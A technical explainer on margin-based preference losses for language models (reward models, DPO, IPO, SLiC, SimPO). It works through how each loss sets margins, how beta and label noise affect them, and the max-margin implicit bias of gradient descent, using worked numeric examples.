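# What margin-based preference losses imply about how learned preferences generalize

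## Preference pairs, rewards and the several meanings of margin

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers use comparisons between responses to adjust a language model, or a separate model that scores its output. A human or machine annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Most training objectives in use turn each comparison into a loss that depends only on the *margin*, the gap between the better response's score and the worse one's. Training widens that gap on the pairs in the dataset. How training generalizes to other prompts and responses depends a good deal on which gap one means and what one hopes will carry over.

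### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

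Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum is the log-probability of the response. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41.

Log-probabilities of real responses are far lower. If each token of a 200-token reply has probability one half, the reply has log-probability −139, or a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so in practice the model will never produce exactly that text. Each extra token can only lower the log-probability, which penalises chosen responses because they tend to be longer, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out.

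### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a recipe in which both responses come from a model that has already learned from example answers, and people pick the one they prefer. Many current datasets use no human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and their rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. So the model being trained may have written neither response, and may assign both a low probability.

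To learn from such pairs one needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^r$, where $r$ can be any real number, gives

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

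The number $r$ is the reward. If two responses differ in reward by 0, each wins half the time. If they differ by 1, the response with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3.4, it wins about 97% of the time. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these figures, so comparisons give information only about differences between rewards for the same prompt, not about their absolute level.

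An explicit reward model computes $r$ with a small extra part. The language model reads prompt and response and produces an internal representation, a long vector $h$, and a linear head $u$ converts it into a single score, $r = \langle u, h\rangle$. Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which for one pair means minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and it falls towards zero as the chosen response's reward rises further above the rejected one's. In the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

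### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, starts from the objective of that second stage: find the policy $\pi$ (the reinforcement-learning word for a model that chooses outputs) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

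The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which preference training starts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference.

Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Apart from a term that does not involve $\pi$, this is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

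$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but computing it is infeasible because it sums over every possible response.

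The trick is to read the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the response. The chosen and rejected responses answer the same prompt, so when one subtracts the reward of one from that of the other, as Bradley-Terry requires, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and disappears. Putting the trainable model in the place of $\pi^*$ yields the DPO loss for one pair:

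$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the explicit reward model's loss with a different reward substituted. This implicit reward is $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a DPO-trained model can serve as an implicit reward model, scoring responses without an extra head. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss scales every pair's gradient by the same factor, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives. This factor shrinks as a pair's margin grows.

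### Three margins

The log-probability margin compares the two responses under one model:

$$\delta_\theta = \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x).$$

The reward margin is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For an explicit reward model it is $\langle u, h^+ - h^-\rangle$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the representations of the two responses. For DPO, rearranging the logarithms gives

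$$m = \beta\,(\delta_\theta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

so the loss rewards improvement on the reference and not a positive $\delta_\theta$ as such. Suppose the reference model has $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} = -5$ on some pair and training lifts this to $-2$. The reward margin is now positive and the loss has dropped below $\ln 2$, but the rejected response is still about seven times as probable as the chosen one.

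Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat such cases as violating a hidden assumption in DPO's derivation. That seems too strong, because the algebra above never requires the optimal policy to favour the chosen response, and they grant that RLHF with the same reference model and the same $\beta$ can have the same outcome. The case does show that a pair can have a positive reward margin without a positive log-probability margin.

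Both of these margins can grow merely because weights grow. Multiplying the head $u$ of an explicit reward model by ten makes every reward margin ten times larger but doesn't change how the model ranks any two responses. The loss on a pair with margin 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. Scaling up the last layer of a language model has the same effect on the log-probability margin for single-token responses, because that margin is the difference between two of the layer's outputs.

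The normalised margin removes this effect by dividing by the size of the weights. For the explicit model with a fixed representation, it is the reward margin divided by $\|u\|$. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the definition to networks in which multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. There the normalised margin of a training set is

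$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \frac{\min_i m_i(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

the smallest margin over the training examples divided by the matching power of the weight norm. Theorists insist on the division for a practical reason. A guarantee based on the raw margin would improve without limit as one scaled up the last layer, although the error rate had not moved, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) concludes that such a guarantee is invalid.

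A language model under DPO does not fit this definition directly, because its reward margin starts at zero with weights that are anything but zero. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, handle this by approximating the margin near the reference model:

$$m_i \approx \langle \Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)\big).$$

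The vector $\Phi_i$ is the direction in weight space that raises the margin of pair $i$ fastest, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights since the start of training. We therefore divide by $\|\Delta\theta\|$, the distance from the reference, rather than by the norm of the full weights.

Within this approximation, doubling $\Delta\theta$ doubles every reward margin $m$, so it never changes which response in a pair has the higher implicit reward. It can change which response the DPO model is more likely to generate. The log-probability margin is $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + m/\beta$, and because $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays fixed while $m/\beta$ doubles, the sum can change sign.

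Papers use these names inconsistently. Sasaki and Sato call the reward margin the "log-probability margin". Some losses also use a length-normalised margin, which divides each response's log-probability by the number of tokens in the response. This normalisation is unrelated to the size of the weights.

### Three responses, one margin

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators prefer A to B, and nobody has compared C with anything. Two trained policies might look like this:

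| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| C (not in the pair) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Under both policies A is 30 times as probable as B, so the log-probability margin is $\ln 30$, about 3.4. The reference model has a margin of zero on this pair, so the reward margin is $\beta\ln 30$ for both policies, and their DPO losses are equal at any given $\beta$ (0.033 at $\beta = 1$, 0.54 at $\beta = 0.1$). But the probability of A rises from 0.40 to 0.60 under Policy 1 and falls to 0.30 under Policy 2. Policy 2 gives C, which may be a bad answer, in roughly seven samples out of ten.

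These are two points on a line. Any policy that gives B a probability $t$ and A a probability $30t$, with $t$ between 0 and 1/31, has the same margin and loss, and the probability of A can be anything from just above 0 to 0.97. The derivation of DPO does not single out one of these policies either, because each is the exact optimum $\pi^*$ for some reward function. These functions differ in the reward of C, about which the data contain no information. In a real model, which of these policies training reaches depends on how the weights link the three probabilities.

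Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this under-specification and analyze it across a family of losses. On a dataset of summaries, chosen and rejected log-probabilities both rose in one of their training runs and both fell in another, while the margin grew in each. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report results that closely match the toy example. They trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the same dialogue preferences with several losses. Two of these widened the log-probability margin by the same 8.48 units, but the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 0.95 under one and rose by 1.17 under the other.

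### Ranking, probability and generated text

"Does the preference generalize?" can accordingly mean at least three things.

Generalization can mean ranking new pairs correctly, so that the model scores the better response higher in pairs from outside the training data. The share of held-out pairs it ranks correctly is its ranking accuracy, which is hard to interpret unless the score is specified. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, rank by reward. Chen and colleagues rank by raw log-probability, reasoning that people sample from the model and not from its ratio to the reference. The two scores can rank a pair differently, as they do in the toy example. Under Policy 1, A is more probable than C, but C has the higher implicit reward because its probability grew by a factor of 1.9, while A's grew by only 1.5.

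Or it can concern how probable the model makes each response relative to the reference. A correct ranking does not determine these probabilities, as the two policies above show for A and B. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss is also falling.

Win rate, the usual measure of the generated text that users see, is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's output to a rival's. Ranking accuracy is a doubtful substitute for win rate because, as *Preference learning made easy* (2025) notes, the held-out pairs may consist of responses that the model would hardly ever write.

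Razin and colleagues built a task to separate ranking from generation. Each prompt describes a graph, and the response should list its vertices in an order that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained the language model Pythia-1B as an implicit reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. It ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly by reward, slightly more than the 98.0% ranked correctly by an explicit reward model. When asked to generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

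The accompanying theorem shows that an implicit reward model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a reward margin of $m$ while the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{m/\beta}$. With the toy example's margin, that factor is 30. If the reference model produces a correct route once in a trillion samples, the trained model may do so only about once in 33 billion.

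## How far each loss pushes the margin

A margin-based loss depends only on the margins, and its shape determines how large they should be. Most methods use one of three shapes. The logistic loss of reward models and DPO keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which is flat beyond a threshold. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss, which is lowest at one target margin and rises on both sides of it.

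Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write all three as functions of the reward margin $m$, which makes them easy to compare. By the chain rule, the gradient of any such loss $\ell$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(m) = -w(m)\,\nabla_\theta m, \qquad w(m) = -\ell'(m).$$

The weight $w$ is the strength with which a pair pushes its own margin up. A negative weight pushes the margin down.

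| Loss | Formula | Weight $w(m)$ | Where the push ends | Best margin if 80% of labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (reward models, DPO) | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | nowhere | 1.39 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 below $m=1$, 0 above | at 1 | 1 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(m-\tfrac12)^2$ | $1-2m$ | at ½, then it reverses | 0.3 |
| Logistic with target $\gamma$ | $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$ | $\sigma(\gamma-m)$ | nowhere | 2.15 for $\gamma=1$ |

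The last column gives the margin that minimises the average loss over the labels for a single pair, judged by many annotators, when 80% of the annotators favoured the chosen response.

### Pressure that fades without ending

Under the logistic loss, a pair has weight 0.5 at a reward margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10. Past the first few units, each unit of margin divides the weight by about 2.7, but the weight never reaches zero.

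Suppose there is only one pair and its margin $m$ grows at a rate equal to its weight. Solving $dm/dt = \sigma(-m)$ from $m=0$ gives $t = m + e^m - 1$, so the margin reaches 2 after 8.4 units of time, 5 after 152 and 10 after about 22,000. Although no finite margin minimizes the loss, growth is so slow that a training run of ordinary length ends at a moderate margin. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so when all the pairs' weights shrink together, the steps shrink much less and margins grow faster.

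The fading is useful. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss without it, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one at constant strength. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it produced long strings of the word "when".

### What beta changes

DPO's reward margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a reward margin of 5 therefore means that the log-probability margin has changed by 50 nats (units of natural logarithm). The ratio of the two probabilities has changed by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$.

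With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward margin of 5 requires the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses to grow by 50 nats relative to the reference model. Responses are long, so this change is spread over many tokens. If both responses have 200 tokens, making every chosen token 13% more probable and every rejected token 12% less probable is enough. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, where the same reward margin takes only 10 nats.

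If $d$ is the change in the log-probability margin, the loss pushes on $d$ with strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. At the start, this is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.25 for $\beta=0.5$. Once $d$ reaches 10 nats, it is 0.027 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.0033 for $\beta=0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the push stronger at first but makes it fade sooner. With RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues used, the difference in initial strength matters less than the difference in fading. $\beta$ sets how far the margin grows before the push fades, but it doesn't cap the margin.

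### Why a pair labelled once looks certain

In the objective behind DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this penalty has no effect when the labels are unanimous.

Suppose annotators always prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap $\Delta r$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio of $y^+$ to $y^-$ by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, which is also infinite, however large $\beta$ is. The policy therefore never produces $y^-$, even if the reference model made it very probable.

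Compare a pair on which repeated labels agree 80% of the time. The average loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-m),$$

and its derivative is zero where $\sigma(m) = 0.8$, which gives $m = \ln 4$, about 1.39. The disagreeing fifth of the labels pushes back, and the push grows as the margin does. Now $\beta$ has its intended effect. Relative to the reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $4^{1/\beta}$, which is 4 at $\beta=1$ and about a million at $\beta=0.1$.

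Preference datasets rarely contain such repeated labels. With one label per pair, the observed agreement is always 100%, whatever annotators as a whole think. Even with three annotators, a response that people favour 80% of the time wins all three votes in 51% of cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for language models, where the space of possible responses is so large that most appear in the data once or never.

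"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO using a policy over three actions, a, b and c, and one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 steps of Adam, DPO had put all the probability on a at every setting of the penalty for moving away from the uniform reference policy. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

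The same paper suggests why two-stage RLHF may be less affected. Its reward models are underfitted in practice, so their reward gaps stay finite and the penalty in the second stage can still limit how far the policy moves. But a DPO run that stops at a reward margin of 3 has shifted the log-probability margin by $3/\beta$, exactly as much as the optimal RLHF policy does for a reward model with that margin. Any advantage for RLHF therefore depends on how far people train each kind of model in practice.

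The argument also concerns a minimum that no finite run reaches. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on summary preferences, using seven values of $\beta$. They found that $\beta$ clearly affected the final KL divergence from the reference model under all three losses, including DPO. IPO generally ended closer to the reference at the same $\beta$. The weakness that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues identified therefore seems real, but the claim that the penalty is ignored describes the limit of training better than its usual result.

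### Losses with a stopping point

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, apply the hinge to the raw log-probability margin $\delta_\theta$ and use no reference model. With the threshold of 1 from their experiments, the loss for a pair is

$$\max(0,\;1-\delta_\theta) \;-\; \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{ref}}\mid x).$$

The hinge term has gradient $-\nabla_\theta\delta_\theta$ until the chosen response is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable as the rejected one, and zero gradient after that. The second term continues to raise the probability of a target response $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which keeps the model near its starting point. The target is either a human-written summary or the best of several samples from the model.

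The version in the table applies the hinge to the reward margin instead. With $\beta=0.1$, its threshold is 10 nats above the reference model's margin, whereas the original threshold is 1 nat regardless of the reference. Results for "SLiC" in different papers may therefore come from losses that push the margin quite different distances.

A threshold on the margin also leaves much of the model's other behavior unconstrained. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled summaries that other models had written, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the model's summaries kept getting longer. Training on ranked samples from their own model converged.

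IPO arrives at its target by changing the objective. RLHF with Bradley-Terry rewards in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison, which are unbounded. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues maximise the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, so the reward term can no longer overwhelm the KL penalty. In their sampled loss, each pair enters twice. In its labelled order, the difference of log-ratios $h$ has the target $1/\beta$; with the order swapped, it has the target 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, so up to a constant the loss is

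$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{\beta^2}\Big(m-\frac12\Big)^2, \qquad h = \delta_\theta - \delta_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The gradient of the IPO loss is $2\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)\nabla_\theta h$, which changes sign at the target $h=\tfrac{1}{2\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, the target is a shift of 5 nats from the reference model in the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the labels are unanimous, the chosen response ends with probability 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. If only a share $p$ of the labels agree, the expected loss is lowest at a reward margin of $p-\tfrac12$, which is the 0.3 in the table when $p=0.8$.

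(Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues set the target at $m=1$, twice the original. Their IPO with $\beta=0.1$ has the same target shift as the original with $\beta=0.05$, which makes its low divergence from the reference all the more notable.)

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with resolving DPO's over-optimisation. The Pythia runs support a weaker claim. IPO was less prone to decline with further training, but it still declined in every model except the largest.

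Reaching IPO's fixed target does not always correct the reference model's ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\beta)$ nats (5 nats at $\beta=0.1$), a model with zero IPO loss still gives that response the higher log-probability. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that one target for all pairs pushes nearly tied responses too far apart and holds clearly different ones too close together. The objection is fair, but a single label doesn't show which pairs are nearly tied, so identifying them requires ratings or a separate reward model.

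### Targets inside a logistic loss

Some methods do bring in such information, or simply demand a clearer win, by subtracting a target from the margin before applying the logistic loss. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) trains its reward models with

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-) - \gamma\big),$$

where $\gamma$ depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response. In the larger of two variants, $\gamma$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure".

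SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, uses the same constant for every pair. It drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. If $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair meets its target when the chosen response is ahead by half a nat per token. For two 200-token responses, that is 100 nats in all.

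ODPO, or DPO with an offset, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), keeps DPO's reward margin and subtracts an offset that increases with the gap between the two responses' quality scores:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \gamma(x,y^+,y^-)\big).$$

One can read the target as a handicap that the chosen response must overcome. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such margin terms and length normalisation fit within a general theory of human choice, so they need not be ad hoc. This result does not determine how large the target should be.

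Training continues to push a pair's margin $m$ up after it reaches the target $\gamma$. The weight on the pair is $\sigma(\gamma - m)$, which is the ordinary logistic weight curve shifted right by $\gamma$, with the same tail. The weight is one half at the target and then falls towards zero without reaching it. With $\gamma=3$, the weight is 0.73 at a margin of 2, where an ordinary pair would have 0.12. It falls to 0.12 at a margin of 5 and 0.0009 at 10.

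At large margins, where $\sigma(\gamma-m)\approx e^{\gamma}e^{-m}$, the target $\gamma$ has the same effect as counting the pair $e^\gamma$ times. A "significantly better" pair in the Llama 2 variant therefore has 20 times the weight of an "unsure" pair with the same margin. If labels conflict, the target also raises the finite optimal margin, from 1.39 to 2.15 in the 80% case with $\gamma=1$. Both effects favour larger rewards, and in Meta's tests the margin term pushed reward scores towards the extremes.

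The logistic loss needs an added penalty on large margins to have a finite optimum. Label smoothing, one of the baselines in *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026), provides one by replacing each certain label with a soft one. If the loss treats every label as 90% reliable, the best margin is $\ln 9$, about 2.2, by the same calculation that gave $\ln 4$.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) has the reward model output a distribution over the probability that the chosen response wins, and penalises that distribution's divergence from a fixed prior. The paper proves that, with a uniform prior and penalty strength $\lambda$, the optimal margin is $\ln(1+1/\lambda)$, which is 0.69 for $\lambda=1$ and 2.4 for $\lambda=0.1$.

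### What limits margins in practice

Early stopping does most to limit the margin. Meta's team trained its reward models for a single pass over the data because longer training had led to over-fitting. In the Pythia experiments, most runs with a small $\beta$ produced their best summaries within the first quarter of one pass. Since logistic margins grow roughly with the logarithm of training time, stopping early acts much like a soft cap on the margin, set by the learning rate and the optimizer as well as the loss.

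Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in principle makes the optimal margin finite. For a linear reward head $u$ trained on one pair whose representations are distance 1 apart, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2$, the margin $m$ stops growing where $\sigma(-m)=\lambda m$. This happens at 3.4 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 for $\lambda=0.001$.

Weight decay probably has only a slight effect in a short fine-tuning run. The peak learning rate for Llama 2's largest reward model was $5\times10^{-6}$. With AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, and a typical decay coefficient of 0.1, each step at that rate shrinks the weights by one part in two million. A pass over all 2.9 million comparisons listed in the Llama 2 report, in batches of 512, would shrink them by at most 0.3%. In DPO, ordinary weight decay is also a poor substitute for the KL penalty because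 it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference model.

Shared parameters matter more, because they prevent the model from setting each pair's margin independently. Suppose ten different prompts produce pairs that the model represents identically, and the label goes one way in eight of them and the other way in two. Each pair has only one label, but the model's best margin is $\ln 4$ in the majority direction. The certainty that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worry about requires a model flexible enough to tell the pairs apart, as large language models often are.

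Shared weights also prevent IPO from hitting its target on every pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in their weights, apart from the normalising term, IPO is ordinary linear regression with the same target value for every pair. If a single weight controls two pairs, and the second responds to it twice as strongly as the first, the best fit gives them reward margins of 0.3 and 0.6 against a target of 0.5. The second pair has overshot, so its loss term pushes its margin back down. Under a hinge loss, an overshooting pair would contribute no gradient, so updates for other pairs could carry its margin well past the threshold.

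Pairs with equal weights can also have margins that grow by different amounts. For an explicit reward model, the gradient on the linear head is the weight times $h^+-h^-$. One small step of plain gradient descent on the head therefore increases the pair's margin in proportion to the squared distance between the two representations, so with equal weights, a pair whose representations are half as far apart gains a quarter as much margin.

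Xie and colleagues compared pairs with nearly the same reward margin and found that gradients were consistently larger when the two responses' representations were further apart. Responses in reasoning pairs may differ by a single decisive error, and these pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Dividing each pair's weight by the distance between its representations, relative to a running average, improved accuracy on the reasoning part of the RewardBench benchmark by over five percentage points.

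If the model can rank every training pair correctly at once, no conflict between pairs limits the margins. Under a logistic loss, with or without a target, the margins then grow for as long as training continues. In simple models, the weights turn towards the max-margin direction as they grow.

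## Which solution gradient descent approaches on separable preference data

A set of preference pairs is *separable* for a model if some setting of the weights gives every pair a positive reward margin. The logistic loss can then get arbitrarily close to zero, but only if the weights keep growing, and usually many directions of growth work. Two models whose weights grew in different directions can rank every training pair correctly and still disagree about new pairs, so the direction training takes can affect how the model generalizes. *Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution among the many that fit the data.

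### Weights that grow, a direction that settles

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified this direction for models that are linear in their weights. Suppose pair $i$ has a fixed feature vector $x_i$ and the margin $\langle w, x_i\rangle$. Let $\hat w$ be the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1:

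$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle w, x_i\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

It points in the max-margin direction, the one with the largest smallest normalised margin, which equals $1/\|\hat w\|$. A support vector machine, a classic method for separating two classes, computes the same vector. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss gives

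$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ counts steps and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of $w$ therefore grows like $\log t$ and its direction approaches that of $\hat w$, with an error that shrinks like $1/\log t$. The loss falls much faster, like $1/t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction.

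The starting point has no effect on the limit. The original proof assumes a small step size, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the result to any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. The theorem also assumes a model without a constant term. This restricts ordinary classifiers but doesn't matter for preference data, because a constant added to every reward cancels within each pair.

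This happens because the logistic weight at a large margin $m$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so the downhill direction is roughly $\sum_i e^{-m_i}x_i$. Suppose $w$ has length $g$ and two pairs have normalised margins of 1 and 1.5. The easier pair then has $e^{-g/2}$ times the weight of the harder one, which is 0.37 at $g=2$, 0.0067 at $g=10$ and 0.000045 at $g=20$. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest margin. Since $w$ is the running total of these gradient contributions, its direction approaches a positive combination of the hardest pairs' features, which is the optimality condition for $\hat w$. The pairs in this combination are the support pairs.

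Multiplying a pair's loss by a fixed factor changes only the remainder $\rho$. The targets $\gamma$ from the previous section also change only $\rho$, because at large margins they act like a factor of $e^\gamma$. Annotators' strength ratings can therefore change which pairs have the most influence in a real run, but not the direction that plain gradient descent would eventually converge to.

### Three pairs worked through

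If three training pairs have features $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(3,3)$, then $w=(w_1,w_2)$ must satisfy $w_1\ge1$, $2w_2\ge1$ and $3w_1+3w_2\ge1$. The shortest solution is $\hat w=(1, 0.5)$, which gives the pairs margins of 1, 1 and 4.5. Only the first two are support pairs, and $\hat w = 1\cdot(1,0)+\tfrac14\cdot(0,2)$.

An unseen pair whose chosen-minus-rejected difference is $(-1,3)$ gets a margin of $-1+1.5=0.5$, so the model ranks it correctly. A pair with difference $(-1,1)$ gets $-0.5$, so the model ranks it wrongly. When the normalised margin is large, margin theory can give a guarantee about the share of unseen pairs that the model ranks correctly, but not about any single pair.

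When gradient descent starts from $w=0$ and takes very small steps on the summed logistic loss, $w$ is close to $(1,0.5)\ln t + (0,\ln 2)$ for large $t$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size.

| $t$ | $w$ | Angle to the max-margin direction | Margin of the unseen pair $(-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | along $(4,5)$ | 24.8° | slightly positive |
| 10 | (2.24, 1.83) | 12.7° | −0.41 |
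| 1,000 | (6.90, 4.15) | 4.4° | −2.76 |
| 1,000,000 | (13.82, 7.60) | 2.3° | −6.21 |

The model ranks all three training pairs correctly from the first step. It also ranks the unseen pair $(-1,1)$ correctly until about $t=3$, but wrongly after that. So continued training can reverse the ranking of an unseen pair long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

The loss on that unseen pair rises from 0.92 at $t=10$ to 6.2 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$, although the ranking does not change. This makes validation loss a poor guide to ranking accuracy. Soudry and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the data, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The weights had grown, which increased the loss on the remaining mistakes.

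Adding a thousand more copies of $(3,3)$ would not change $\hat w$. Adding the single pair $(-1,1)$ would move it to $(1,2)$, and $(0,2)$ would no longer be a support pair. The number of easy pairs therefore doesn't affect the limit, but a single hard pair can change it a lot, even if the pair is hard only because an annotator clicked the wrong button.

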